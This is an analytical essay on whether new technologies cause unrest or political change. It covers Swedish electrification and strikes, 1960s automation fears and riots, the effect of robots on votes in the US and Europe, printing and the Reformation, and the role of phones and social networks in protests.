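New technology can also cause conflict by giving workers more bargaining power. In Sweden, electricity reached fewer than 5 per cent of parishes in 1906 and more than 40 per cent by 1916, while the country became one of the most strike-prone in the industrial world. Molinder and colleagues used strike records and maps of the power grid for 2,470 parishes to test whether the two were connected.

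Rich or restless parishes might have sought electricity first, so Molinder and colleagues concentrated on 192 parishes near a straight line between two large state power stations, Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east. The state had chosen these sites mainly for their waterfalls and then joined them with a power line, so the parishes along the route got electricity largely because of their location. In 1900 these parishes had averaged 0.35 strikes each, compared with 0.25 elsewhere, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

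The main estimate is that connection to the line raised strikes by 11 per cent, but this figure comes from a formula that adds one to every parish's strike count. The same study has a simpler measure that is easier to interpret, the chance that a parish had any strike in a four-year period. Connection raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. The chance of a strike for higher pay rose by 5.9 points, and the chance of a strike against pay cuts or layoffs rose by 3.6 points.

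Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from workers asking for more, although the data for industry and services are too imprecise to separate the two kinds of strike with confidence. The stated causes of the strikes are stronger evidence. Molinder and colleagues found only two strikes in the full three decades of data that might have been attempts to block new technology.

They explain the rest by bargaining power. Electricity brought new firms and jobs, and the labour force in connected parishes grew by about 11 per cent, so employers had more trouble replacing strikers. Machinery also made stoppages more expensive. Suppose a sawmill earns 100 kronor a day with its old equipment and 300 with electric saws. A ten-day strike would cost the owner 1,000 kronor before electrification and 3,000 after it. If the workers want a raise that would cost 2,000 kronor over the year, the owner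 would save money by sitting out the strike before electrification, but by granting the raise after it. Workers who know this have more reason to strike. Strikes still happen because neither side can be sure how long the other will hold out.

The pattern across parishes fits this explanation. Strikes increased where there was already a lot of industry, but not elsewhere. They did not increase significantly among farm workers, even though electric motors could take over threshing and other hand work, and agriculture's share of the population fell by 2.3 percentage points.

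The farm workers may have been quiet because they could find jobs in industry. They were also much less organised than metal workers. About half of Swedish metal workers belonged to a union by 1900, while farm labourers had no lasting national union until 1918. The official strike statistics did not record violence, so they would not show whether anyone had smashed a motor.

Swedish strikes were generally legal, so most of this conflict does not count as unrest. Still, a historian who saw strikes rise soon after electric motors arrived could easily mistake the strikes for resistance to the motors.

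### The forecast of 1964

American fears about automation grew in the early 1960s, when computers began to control factory machinery. An article published by Caltech (1964) revived Ogburn's language when it described "an enormous mismatch between technological acceleration and social lag". That March, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of 26 writers, academics and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about automation. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and James Boggs, a Black car worker from Detroit.

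The three revolutions were in automation, weapons and human rights, and the memorandum was mostly about automation. The signatories believed that computers and self-regulating machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human work. Unless the government took drastic measures, they wrote, "the nation will be thrown into unprecedented economic and social disorder". They wanted to weaken the link between jobs and income.

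"The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum, offered some evidence of a job shortage. Official unemployment had been at or above 5.5 per cent since the decade began. The memorandum estimated that over 8 million people lacked jobs and wanted them, twice the official count, which left out many who had stopped looking. By its figures, private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts, and would create almost none in future. It considered Black workers the hardest hit, with unemployment of about 30 per cent among Black teenagers.

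Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on automation, in his *Letter to the President of the Senate* (9 March 1964). Congress set it up that August. A review of its work in The New York Review of Books described its purpose as "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". The commission's 14 members included the economist Robert Solow and the sociologist Daniel Bell.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published *Technology and the American Economy* in 1966, two years after the memorandum. The commission accepted that machines eliminated particular jobs and hurt particular people, but blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand for goods and services. It argued that if people and governments spent more, employers would need more workers even as each worker produced more. The economist Ben Seligman, who had signed the memorandum,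 disagreed. In *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, he argued that output had been growing by as much as 6 per cent a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled.

Employment grew as the commission expected. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2014) gives unemployment rates of 5.0 per cent in August 1964 and 3.8 per cent in February 1966, when the report appeared. Unemployment averaged about 3.5 per cent in 1969, when over 8 million more people had jobs than in 1964. The share of adults working or looking for work also rose, which suggests that the official rate was not falling only because people had stopped looking.

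The Vietnam War makes this an imperfect test because it increased military spending and took young men out of the labour market. The signatories had already written that military spending was holding unemployment down. But that effect still supports the commission's point that enough demand could put people to work, whatever it was for. The forecast that private industry would almost stop creating jobs was wrong.

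### Automation and the urban riots of the 1960s

The memorandum's prediction of disorder could still have seemed correct. Large riots broke out in Harlem in 1964, the Watts district of Los Angeles in 1965, and Newark and Detroit in 1967. More than a hundred cities had riots after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968.

There is a reasonable case for connecting the riots with machines. Detroit lost over 130,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963, and the historian Thomas Sugrue names automation and the relocation of plants among the causes. Mechanical cotton pickers had also eliminated Southern farm work that many Black families had depended on before moving to northern cities. In 1968 the Kerner Commission, which President Johnson appointed to investigate the riots, listed unemployment and underemployment among the most serious grievances, together with police conduct and poor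 housing.

Unemployment among non-white workers fell from 9.6 per cent in 1964 to 6.7 per cent in 1968 while the riots became more frequent, which is a problem for this explanation. Many of the riots began with a confrontation between police and Black residents. The Kerner Commission found that the typical rioter was a young man who had always lived in the city where he rioted, so displaced cotton workers are unlikely to have been the main participants, although some rioters may have been their children.

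In the early 1970s, the sociologist Seymour Spilerman compared cities and found that the number of riots depended mostly on the size of the Black population and whether the city was in the South. Once he allowed for these, unemployment and poverty explained little. His study did not measure automation, and nobody seems to have tested whether cities that lost more jobs to machines had more riots. Automation may have worsened conditions in places such as Detroit, but there is much stronger evidence that discrimination and policing caused riots.

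### What differed between the cases

| | Croppers, Yorkshire, 1812 | Threshers, England, 1830 | Telephone operators, US, 1920–40 | Farm workers, Sweden, 1906–20 | Factory workers, US, 1960s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of job loss** | About a decade | Decades, felt each winter | One day in each city | Gradual | Mostly gradual |
| **Geographic concentration** | High | Spread over corn-growing counties | Spread over hundreds of cities | Spread over many farms | High in some industrial cities |
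| **Other work** | Scarce during the slump | Scarce in winter | Offices and restaurants, less in the Depression | Growing industry | Plentiful by 1966, less so for Black workers |
| **Organisation** | Strong | Weak | Company unions | Weak until 1918 | Strong unions |
| **Right to vote** | Very few | Very few | Yes, from 1920 | Most men from 1909 | Yes, but obstructed for Black Southerners until 1965 |
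| **Response** | Machine breaking | Machine breaking and arson | No known riots | No clear rise in strikes | Mostly bargaining; link to urban riots unproven |

The best-supported explanation is that other work was available. The link between threshing machines and riots was weaker near manufacturing towns, and the telephone study shows in detail how a local economy can absorb people who would have done a job that no longer exists. But neither study followed displaced workers to see whether those who found new jobs were less likely to protest.

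No study of these cases has isolated the effect of speed. The operators lost their jobs suddenly and did not riot, so sudden job loss is not enough to cause a riot. The threshers rioted over a machine that had been spreading for decades. But the two groups also differed in age, sex, income and nearly everything else in the table.

Geographic concentration plausibly mattered too, though nobody has measured how much. Telephone operators in one city worked side by side, but they lost their jobs years before or after operators in the next city, so operators across a whole region never had the same grievance at the same time. Croppers around Huddersfield and Leeds, by contrast, faced the same machines in the same few years.

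Organisation among workers can make violence more or less likely. In 1830 riots spread more readily into parishes with a history of petitioning, and the croppers had raised money for lawyers long before they broke machines. But a strong union also gives an employer somebody to negotiate with. In 1960, dockworkers on the American west coast agreed to accept new machinery in return for guarantees. The effect of a union probably depends on whether the employer will negotiate with it and whether the law recognises it.

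Voting rights are the hardest condition to judge because they spread in the same period as unions, higher wages, public relief and professional police, any of which could have reduced machine breaking. Voting rights do not guarantee peace, since Black residents of Los Angeles and Detroit could vote when they rioted.

The telephone changeovers could provide a better test of whether other work prevents unrest. Researchers already know the dates for hundreds of cities, and that young women's employment fell afterward where the Depression was severe but not, on average, elsewhere. If other work does prevent unrest, strikes and sabotage by operators should have been more common in the cities where the Depression was severe. Local newspapers reported nearly every changeover, so they may also have recorded any trouble that followed.

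## Have robots and computers changed how people vote?

Workers who lose out to machines in today's rich democracies can usually vote, and researchers who study the political effects of robots and computers have mostly counted votes instead of riots. Elections are easier to study because every county in a country votes under much the same rules, so a study of 3,000 American counties has 3,000 results to compare. Attacks on industrial robots are so rare that almost every county would have a count of zero. Surveys also ask people how they voted, whereas few people would admit to arson in an interview.

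A vote for a radical party might replace unrest or lead to it. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) write that English workers who had no vote in Parliament voted against machines "with sticks and stones". On this view, radical votes could reduce unrest in a country. But they could also lead to unrest if the party disappoints its supporters or encourages them to use force. Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018) reports that Frey and his co-authors saw the 2016 American election as a possible sign of worse to come.

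There is little evidence to decide between these views. *Climate of Hate*, a German study, reports that far-right votes and right-wing hate crimes are correlated with similar factors. This counts against a simple trade-off between voting and violence, but it doesn't show that one leads to the other. Supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol in January 2021 after he lost an election. The political scientist Robert Pape studied the first people arrested. He found that only about 9 per cent were unemployed and about 40 per cent owned businesses or had white-collar jobs, so displaced factory workers were probably not the main participants.

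### How researchers measure exposure to robots

The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counts robots by country and industry, but nobody publishes a count for each town. Researchers therefore estimate a region's robot adoption from its earlier mix of industries and the number of robots each industry later added nationwide.

Two invented regions show how this works.

| Industry | Share of jobs, region A | Share of jobs, region B | National rise in robots per 1,000 workers |
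|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 20% | 2% | 12 |
| Food | 10% | 18% | 1 |
| Everything else | 70% | 80% | 0 |

Region A's exposure is 0.20 × 12 + 0.10 × 1 = 2.5 extra robots per thousand workers. Region B's is 0.02 × 12 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.42. Both are estimates that assume factories added robots at the average rate for their industry, so the car plant in region A may not have bought any.

The earlier mix of jobs matters because robots can change the later one. If robots had already replaced the car plant's workers, a measure based on the final number of jobs would make region A look barely exposed to robots.

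The difference between the two regions comes entirely from the car industry. Any other trouble in that industry, such as pay cuts or cheap imports, would look like an effect of robots unless the researcher adjusted for it. To reduce this problem, many studies use robot adoption in other countries as an instrumental variable, since a German carmaker's robot purchases should not depend on conditions in Michigan.

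The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo first used the measure to study jobs. In 2020 they estimated that one more robot per thousand American workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. If robots also changed how people voted, the losses behind that change were probably modest for the average resident, though much larger for people who lost their jobs.

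### The American election of 2016

Frey and colleagues asked whether counties more exposed to robots between 2011 and 2015 moved further towards Trump. They compared the Republican share of the two-party vote in 2012 and 2016 for 3,108 counties in 722 local labour markets. On average, the share rose by 5.88 percentage points.

They then adjusted for unemployment, education, age, race, manufacturing jobs, Chinese imports and other differences. The table gives their estimates for one extra robot per thousand workers, and the implied difference between a county at the 75th percentile of exposure (0.99) and one at the 25th (0.33).

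| Method | Extra Republican share per robot | Difference between the two counties |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| All adjustments, within states | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| The same, using industries of 1980 as the instrument | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |
| The same, using industries of 1980 and European robots | 6.8 points | 4.5 points |

All four estimates are positive. The last was the best check on the others, but its margin of error is nearly 12 points either way, so it is almost useless. Using the industries of 1980 keeps recent changes in a county's economy from biasing the estimate, but that instrument still relies on robot adoption in American industries. If American carmakers were buying robots while moving plants to Mexico, it could not separate the effects of the robots from those of the moves. Using European robot adoption should have solved this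 problem, but with all the adjustments included, it predicted American exposure too weakly.

Frey and colleagues next used the estimate of 1.3 points to recalculate the election with less growth in robots.

| | Actual result | Robot growth 10% smaller | 75% smaller | 95% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's margin in Michigan | 0.22% | −0.20% | −2.92% | −3.75% |
| Trump's margin in Wisconsin | 0.76% | 0.66% | −0.05% | −0.26% |
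| Trump's margin in Pennsylvania | 0.72% | 0.64% | 0.15% | −0.01% |
| Trump's electoral votes (270 needed) | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

Trump still wins if robot growth is 75 per cent smaller. He loses the election only in the last column, where he loses Pennsylvania by 0.01 per cent of about six million votes, or roughly 600 votes. The estimate behind these figures has a margin of error that runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 points. With the simpler estimate of 0.5 points, the result in the last column changes only in Michigan, and Trump wins with 290 electoral votes.

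The recalculation also assumes that robots had no effect on votes in places without them. Comparing counties can show that car towns moved further towards Trump than other towns, but not whether robots raised or lowered his vote nationwide. Frey and colleagues advise interpreting the result carefully. Their evidence for a link between robots and voting in exposed counties is much stronger than their evidence that robots decided the election.

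Trump hardly mentioned technology in the campaign. He promised to bring back factory and mining jobs, which may have appealed to displaced workers whatever they blamed for losing their jobs. In a 2014 survey of jobless Americans aged 25 to 54, 35 per cent cited being replaced by technology as a reason they were not working, and 32 per cent cited jobs moving overseas.

### The radical right in western Europe

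County results cannot show who changed their vote, so Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, used surveys of individuals in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. Radical-right parties combine nationalism with opposition to immigration.

A person's current job can hide how robots have affected them, since someone who lost a factory job to robots and became a night watchman would seem safe from automation. Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated which jobs a person of that age, sex and education would probably have held in the same region before robots spread. They combined these estimates with a score for how easily machines could do each job and with the pace of robot adoption in the country that year.

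Suppose a man with vocational training would have had a 60 per cent chance of operating machinery (score 0.8) and a 40 per cent chance of driving a lorry (score 0.3). His average score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. If robot adoption runs at 2 units, his vulnerability is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A graduate in the same region with an average score of 0.2 has a vulnerability of 0.4. Both are more vulnerable in a year when their country buys more robots.

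People at the 75th percentile of vulnerability were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to a summary by Bocconi, the university in Milan where all three researchers worked. Average support in the sample was only about 5 per cent, so this is a large difference. In northern France in 2002, where people's exposure varied widely, the gap reached 6.5 points. More vulnerable people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with government and democracy.

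The main weakness is that the measure predicts people's jobs from characteristics that are linked to voting anyway. In many countries, men with little education support the radical right more than average, partly for reasons unrelated to work. The result is convincing only if the researchers have separated the effect of robots from the existing voting habits of the people most exposed to them. Comparing countries and years with different levels of robot adoption helps, but other changes, such as plant closures, could have affected the same people at the same time.

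Why these voters turned right instead of left is also unclear. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig said he suspected the decline of trade unions was part of the reason. In a 2025 paper on 15 countries, Anelli and co-authors found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, mostly because jobs moved from unionised industries to less unionised ones. This supports Stanig's premise that unions declined, but it does not show that workers voted differently because they had left a union.

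### Fear of decline and the loss of a job

Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, found that radical votes did not come mainly from people who had lost their jobs, which suggests that displacement is not their main cause. He used surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to follow workers in routine jobs, such as machine operators and clerks, who make up 25 to 30 per cent of the workforce in rich countries. He compared those who stayed in routine work with those who left it, and adjusted for differences in who was likely to leave.

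Right-wing populist parties, which claim to speak for ordinary people against an elite, mainly attracted voters who felt their social status was declining. Unemployment and acute hardship did not have the same effect. In an earlier version of the research, Kurer reported that support for these parties faded once people left routine work, whether their new situation was better or worse.

This fits with how routine jobs usually disappear. Many employers stop hiring and let people retire, so workers can keep their jobs for years in an office that gets emptier, while people in other occupations overtake them. Kurer suggests that ordinary welfare policy may do little about this kind of grievance.

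Other measures of decline give similar results. *Who is left behind* looks at people's position in the income ranking. Someone whose pay rises by 2 per cent while everyone else's rises by 10 per cent is no poorer, but has fallen behind. The paper links this loss of position, as distinct from money trouble, to votes for the radical right. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (2025) reports that the risk of unemployment raises support for the far right, even when only one member of a household is at risk.

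Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, come closest to testing Huntington's gap hypothesis on individuals. They used German household surveys to compare the status people could have expected as children with the status they reached as adults. Unlike Huntington's national figures, this method estimates frustration for each person. But the study measures voting rather than rioting, and people can form expectations from their upbringing without any new technology.

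Fear and job loss are partly linked causes. People are more likely to fear for their position when they have seen colleagues dismissed, so job losses could change the votes of many workers who kept their jobs. The Lancashire weavers of 1812 also attacked power looms before the looms had replaced many of them.

### Workers who gain from computers

Research on people who lose from technology can make technology look more disruptive than it is. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) studied everyone still in the British labour force. They linked yearly interviews of about 61,000 people between 1997 and 2017 to figures on the computers, software and communications equipment in 32 industries. They checked whether the same person's pay and politics changed as their industry bought more equipment.

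An extra £1,000 of equipment per worker raised a graduate's take-home pay by about £768 a year. It cut the pay of a worker with no qualifications by £312 and slightly raised that worker's risk of unemployment. In 2015 about 39 per cent of the people studied belonged to groups that earned more without any greater risk of losing work, while about 20 per cent belonged to groups that clearly lost out.

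Those who gained became more content with the political system. For each £1,000 of equipment, graduates were about 0.6 percentage points more likely to vote, about 0.6 points more likely to support the Conservatives and about 1.5 points more likely to support whichever party was in government. The Conservative gains came mostly after 2010, when the party was in power. Labour did not clearly benefit during its time in office. Gallego and colleagues think that those who gain reward the government but also prefer lower taxes and less redistribution, so both motives favoured the same party only when the Conservatives governed.

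Among people with no qualifications, new equipment seemed to increase support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union. The estimated effect was large but very imprecise, because this group made up only about 4 per cent of the sample and the survey recorded support for the party only from 2013. The main analysis followed people only while they stayed in the same industry, so it may understate the reaction of workers who lost their jobs.

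These findings are consistent with the robot studies because the two technologies affect different people. In the United Kingdom in 2017, over 90 per cent of robots were in manufacturing, whereas computers had spread to every industry and helped many office workers. A society can therefore have more radical voters and more satisfied voters at the same time. The satisfied majority may help explain why displacement by computers has rarely led to mass unrest, although the study did not measure unrest.

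### Robots compared with imports

Cheap imports can close factories, as machines can, so they make a useful comparison. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), the economist David Autor and three co-authors found that American areas more exposed to Chinese imports moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections. In elections to Congress, this exposure pushed white-majority areas towards conservative Republicans and made areas where minorities formed the majority more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

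The group had earlier calculated that Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Frey and colleagues named the same three states in their calculation about robots. Both could be right, because in an election this close almost anything that moved 1 per cent of voters was decisive. That is a good reason not to treat either robots or imports as *the* cause of Trump's victory.

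Bekhtiar (2025), in *The decline of manufacturing employment and the rise of the far-right*, compared the effects of robots and imports across 158 local labour markets in Austria, covering eight national elections from 1995 to 2019. The fall in manufacturing jobs explained about a third of the rise in the far-right vote. Robots and trade contributed roughly equally to this effect, so robots alone would account for about a sixth of the rise.

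The evidence for the robots' share is weak. Bekhtiar calculated the margin of error in two ways, and under the more conventional one the effect of robots on votes can't be distinguished from zero. The result for manufacturing jobs as a whole is much firmer. Earlier work on immigration implied that it accounted for 10.4 percentage points of the increase, compared with Bekhtiar's estimate of 5.9 for manufacturing. He calls the difference slight, but the immigration figure is about 75 per cent larger.

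In Austria, the far right gained votes where manufacturing jobs disappeared, but the two traditional governing parties lost about twice as many. The rest of the lost votes went to small parties or were not cast. Hirschman would have called not voting a form of exit. The Communist Party, the only far-left party throughout the period, lost a few votes.

Colantone, quoted by Bocconi, says that import competition can ruin a whole industrial district, whereas firms that buy robots tend to be successful, so a government can in principle tax their gains and share them. Voters seem to react similarly to both shocks, which suggests that those gains have not reached them or have not satisfied them.

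*The Populist Backlash Against Globalization* (2024), by the economist Gábor Scheiring and four colleagues, reviewed 36 studies of economic insecurity, covering automation, trade, unemployment, austerity and other pressures. All 36 reported that insecurity increased support for populists. A common estimate was that it explained about a third of the recent rise in that support, a share similar to Austria's.

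Such perfect agreement is suspicious. If insecurity really does increase populist support, and each of 36 independent studies had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, the chance that all of them would detect it is 0.8³⁶, or about 1 in 3,000. Even with a 95 per cent chance each, it would be only about 16 per cent. Researchers have probably left some weaker results unpublished. Scheiring and colleagues tested for this and found clear signs of it, although the link remained after they corrected for it. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than a third, and the part due to robots and computers smaller still.

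### Is the cause economic or cultural?

Many political scientists attribute radical-right votes to culture, meaning hostility to immigration, attachment to traditional values or fear of losing a dominant position. Anelli and colleagues adjusted for such attitudes and still found an effect of robots, but they may not have been right to adjust. If people dislike immigration for reasons unrelated to work, leaving this out could exaggerate the effect of robots. But if losing a secure job makes people more hostile to immigrants, that hostility is part of the robots' effect, and adjusting for it hides some of that effect. A survey that interviews each person only once cannot show whether the hostility or the job loss came first.

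Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The politics of social status*, combine the two explanations. They argue that economic and cultural changes can both make working-class men feel less respected, and that this anxiety about status leads them to support populists. Kurer's results fit this account well, but almost any finding would fit it unless researchers measure status separately from both income and attitudes.

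Tariffs can please voters without restoring jobs. In *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), Autor and three co-authors studied the import taxes that Trump introduced in 2018 and 2019. These did not noticeably raise employment in the areas they protected, but people there became more likely to vote for him in 2020. Some may have believed that the jobs were coming. Others may have valued a president who took their side, which would suggest that recognition matters as well as pay. Nobody has done a similar study for robots, since governments have rarely tried to protect workers from them.

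### From regions to individuals

A region's vote can change even if its displaced workers vote as they did before. If robots replace 50 people in a town of 1,000 voters and the radical vote rises by 30, the extra votes could all come from displaced workers. They could equally come from shopkeepers who have lost customers, or neighbours who fear being replaced next. Some may come from people who have supported the radical party for years but only now voted.

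Bekhtiar repeated his analysis with election results for single municipalities and found the same pattern, but these results still describe places rather than individual voters. The 2019 version of the European study provides better evidence. Anelli and the same co-authors found that robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties both across election districts and in surveys of individuals. However, the individual measure is partly regional because it includes the local labour market.

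Häusermann (2019), in *Dualization and electoral realignment*, shows how a regional average could mislead about who votes for the radical right. Unemployment and insecure contracts in Europe are most common among service workers, who mostly do not vote. The radical right's support comes from skilled and routine workers in manufacturing, who have traditionally had the secure jobs. A region may therefore have high unemployment and a large radical-right vote, even though those votes come from people with steady factory jobs rather than from the unemployed.

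## Can new means of communication cause unrest without costing jobs?

One version of the claim is that new means of communication, such as pamphlets, phones or social networks, can cause unrest even if no one loses a job. They may let people act on an old grievance they could do little about before. Studies of robots and voting, by contrast, start from job losses or the fear of them.

### How cheaper communication could lead to protest

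New means of communication can lead to protest in two ways. They may give people information that turns them against those in power, such as evidence of corruption. They may also help people who are already angry discover how many others agree with them and arrange where and when to meet. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) separates these effects. Information increases the number of discontented people, while coordination makes each of them more likely to protest.

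Phones can increase protest by helping people coordinate, even if nobody learns anything new about the government. Suppose ten people in a town hate the governor. One will protest alone, another will join after seeing one person protest, a third after seeing two, and so on up to the last, who needs to see all nine others. If each person can keep track of only two others, at most three people will protest. If phones let each person follow five others, as many as six may protest, although nobody has become angrier. The supplement to *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) similarly describes mobile phones as adding neighbours to each person's network.

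But people may also stay at home if they expect a large crowd to manage without them. The economist Davide Cantoni and three colleagues found this in an experiment with Hong Kong students, published in 2019. Students became less likely to join a march after learning that more of their classmates planned to go than they had thought.

A new medium may cause unrest if it spreads faster than censors, police and political parties can adapt to it. Huntington included mass media in social mobilization, but he was concerned with rising aspirations. A new medium can also help people coordinate around demands they already have.

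### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. According to Fourie's *What is an Incunabulum?*, presses reached more than 200 European cities within a few decades. Printers produced about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years and almost 200 million in the next hundred, so average yearly output rose about fivefold. When Martin Luther attacked the Church's sale of indulgences (pardons from punishment for sin) in 1517, printers across Germany reproduced his pamphlets.

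Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether printing helped the Reformation spread. Printers tended to choose rich trading towns with many readers, and these towns might have become Protestant anyway. Rubin therefore used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, since printing spread outwards from there. He estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

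The instrument works only if distance from Mainz was connected with religion solely through printing. But Mainz lay in the Holy Roman Empire, a patchwork of territories where many princes and city councils could defy both the emperor and the pope. This may also have made it easier for cities near Mainz to become Protestant.

Competition between a city's printers, and not just the presence of a press, predicted what they published. Dittmar and Seabold found this in *New media and competition*, a study of the content of books printed in European cities between 1454 and 1600. Moving books between cities was very expensive, they explain in an article for the LSE, so many printers had a local monopoly while others had one or two rivals. A plausible reason that competition mattered is that a lone printer who depended on orders from the Church had more to lose by publishing Luther than one with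 competitors. Cities that produced more Protestant books were also more likely to change their institutions.

Popular demand for Protestant books could also have attracted more printers. Dittmar and Seabold therefore used printers' deaths, which disrupted local competition for reasons unrelated to a city's religion. The data, which Dittmar describes in *New media, competition and growth*, cover more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities.

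Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that books were crucial to Luther's early success in Germany, but doubt that the same was true elsewhere. In France, for example, the authorities banned Protestant books, and sympathisers had to smuggle many of them in from Geneva.

### From religious change to war

Rubin measured whether cities became Protestant, which many did by a council vote or a ruler's order. Neither his study nor Dittmar and Seabold's counted riots or battles.

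The German Peasants' War of 1524–25 is the clearest link between printing and unrest. Rebels in Swabia drew up the Twelve Articles, a list of demands about serfdom, tithes and the right to choose a pastor, and printers issued about 25 editions within a few months. The revolt spread across much of southern and central Germany before the princes' armies crushed it. But large religious revolts were possible without printing. In Bohemia, the followers of the reformer Jan Hus fought off several crusades between 1420 and 1431, before Gutenberg had printed a book. Printing may help explain why Luther's ideas spread so much farther than Hus's.

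The evidence that printing caused unrest is much weaker for the later wars of religion. The French wars began in 1562, and the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, a century after Luther's protest. Religious division contributed to both, but so did foreign armies, rivalry between noble families and disputes over royal power. Nobody has reliably estimated how much of the fighting would have happened without printing. England and Sweden became Protestant, and their kings faced revolts over it, but neither country had a religious civil war on the French scale in the sixteenth century.

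The dates do not fit a simple explanation based on outdated law either. By 1517, printers had been at work for more than sixty years, and the Church had already adapted its law to printing. A papal decree of 1515 required printers to get approval for new books, but the Church could not enforce it where local rulers protected Luther.

### Mobile phones and protest in Africa

Researchers can measure the link between communication and protest much better for mobile phones, because they know where and when coverage arrived. Manacorda and Tesei combined maps of basic mobile coverage, which allowed calls and texts, with records of protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. They compared changes in small areas within the same country.

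Phone companies might have expanded fastest in cities, where protests are common anyway. Manacorda and Tesei therefore used lightning as an instrument, because it damages phone equipment and slows the spread of coverage. Lightning had no link with protests before mobile phones arrived, which makes it less likely that lightning affected protests other than through phone coverage.

Phones increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. *Liberation Technology*, a summary by Manacorda and Tesei for Microeconomic Insights, reports that after economic growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per head rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none, depending on the source of the protest data. The effect was larger in cities, in undemocratic countries, and where the state controlled newspapers and broadcasting.

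Most of the protest data came from news reports. Phones make it easier for journalists to hear about protests, so they could have increased the number of reports without increasing the number of protests. But Manacorda and Tesei found similar results in surveys that asked people whether they had protested, so better reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They estimated from the surveys that information and coordination each accounted for about half of the effect.

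These findings resemble the history of the power looms, which had been running for years before the slump of 1826 led weavers to attack them. In Africa, though, the grievance was a recession that phones had not caused. Phones made it easier to protest. Many of the protests were peaceful, so the estimates do not show how much phones increased unrest in the narrower sense of riots and revolts.

### The VK network and the Russian protests of 2011

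In December 2011, Russians demonstrated in many cities after fraud in that month's parliamentary election. Enikolopov and colleagues studied whether VK, the country's most popular social network, contributed to the demonstrations.

Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and personally approved the first accounts. Most early users were fellow students, whose friends and relatives at home then joined. Enikolopov and colleagues counted how many students each of 625 cities had sent to the university in Durov's five-year cohort, and used that number as an instrument for VK use in 2011. They adjusted for the numbers each city sent in the cohorts before and after, because cities that regularly sent students to St Petersburg might have had different politics.

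"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence From Russia" estimates that a 10 per cent increase in a city's users of VK, a Russian social network, made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19 per cent. The effect was small in absolute numbers. The average city had 117,000 inhabitants and about 17,500 VK users, so a 10 per cent increase is about 1,750 users. Where protests took place, about 0.4 per cent of the population joined them, which is about 470 people in a city of average size. A 19 per cent increase would add about 90 protesters.

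VK seems to have contributed to protests more by helping people coordinate than by turning them against the government. In cities where more people used it, support for the government was higher, and residents surveyed a few weeks before the election were no more willing to protest. Larger cities with users split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests than those with most users on one network, although people discussed the fraud on both. Protests became more common only once about a quarter of a city's population used VK, well above the average of 15 per cent. The example of the ten townspeople would suggest a threshold like this.

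In 2023 the same researchers published a correction, the *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*. The study had adjusted for cities' distances from Moscow and St Petersburg, but the coordinates and distances were wrong for 58 cities. With the right distances, the instrument hardly predicted VK use any more. The table shows the instrument's strength on a scale where researchers usually want at least 10.

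| Method | Strength of instrument | Effect of 10% more users on the chance of a protest |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 11.0 | 4.6 points |
| Correct straight-line distances | 0.7 | 20.6 points, but too imprecise to use |
| Driving distances | 14.4 | 4.3 points |
| Simple comparison, driving distances | – | 0.5 points |

Enikolopov and colleagues prefer driving distances because students mostly travelled by road. They consider the failure of the straight-line version a technical problem, because Russian cities far from Moscow are nearly always far from St Petersburg too, which makes the two distances almost duplicates. As evidence, they added random errors to one of the distances and recovered roughly the original result.

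This explanation is not fully convincing. Among cities equally far from Moscow, those nearer to St Petersburg had clearly more VK users, so the exact distances help predict where the network spread. Random errors in the distances would obscure this pattern, which alone could bring back the old result. The link between Durov's classmates and protests remained after the correction, but it is evidence about VK only if the classmates' home towns also predict VK use. The study still makes it likely that VK encouraged protest, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the preferred estimate is about eight times the estimate from a simple comparison.

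### Mobile internet and trust in government

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks let people browse the web and share videos on their phones. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya compared the spread of 3G with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They followed regions within each country to make national scandals or recessions less likely to distort the result.

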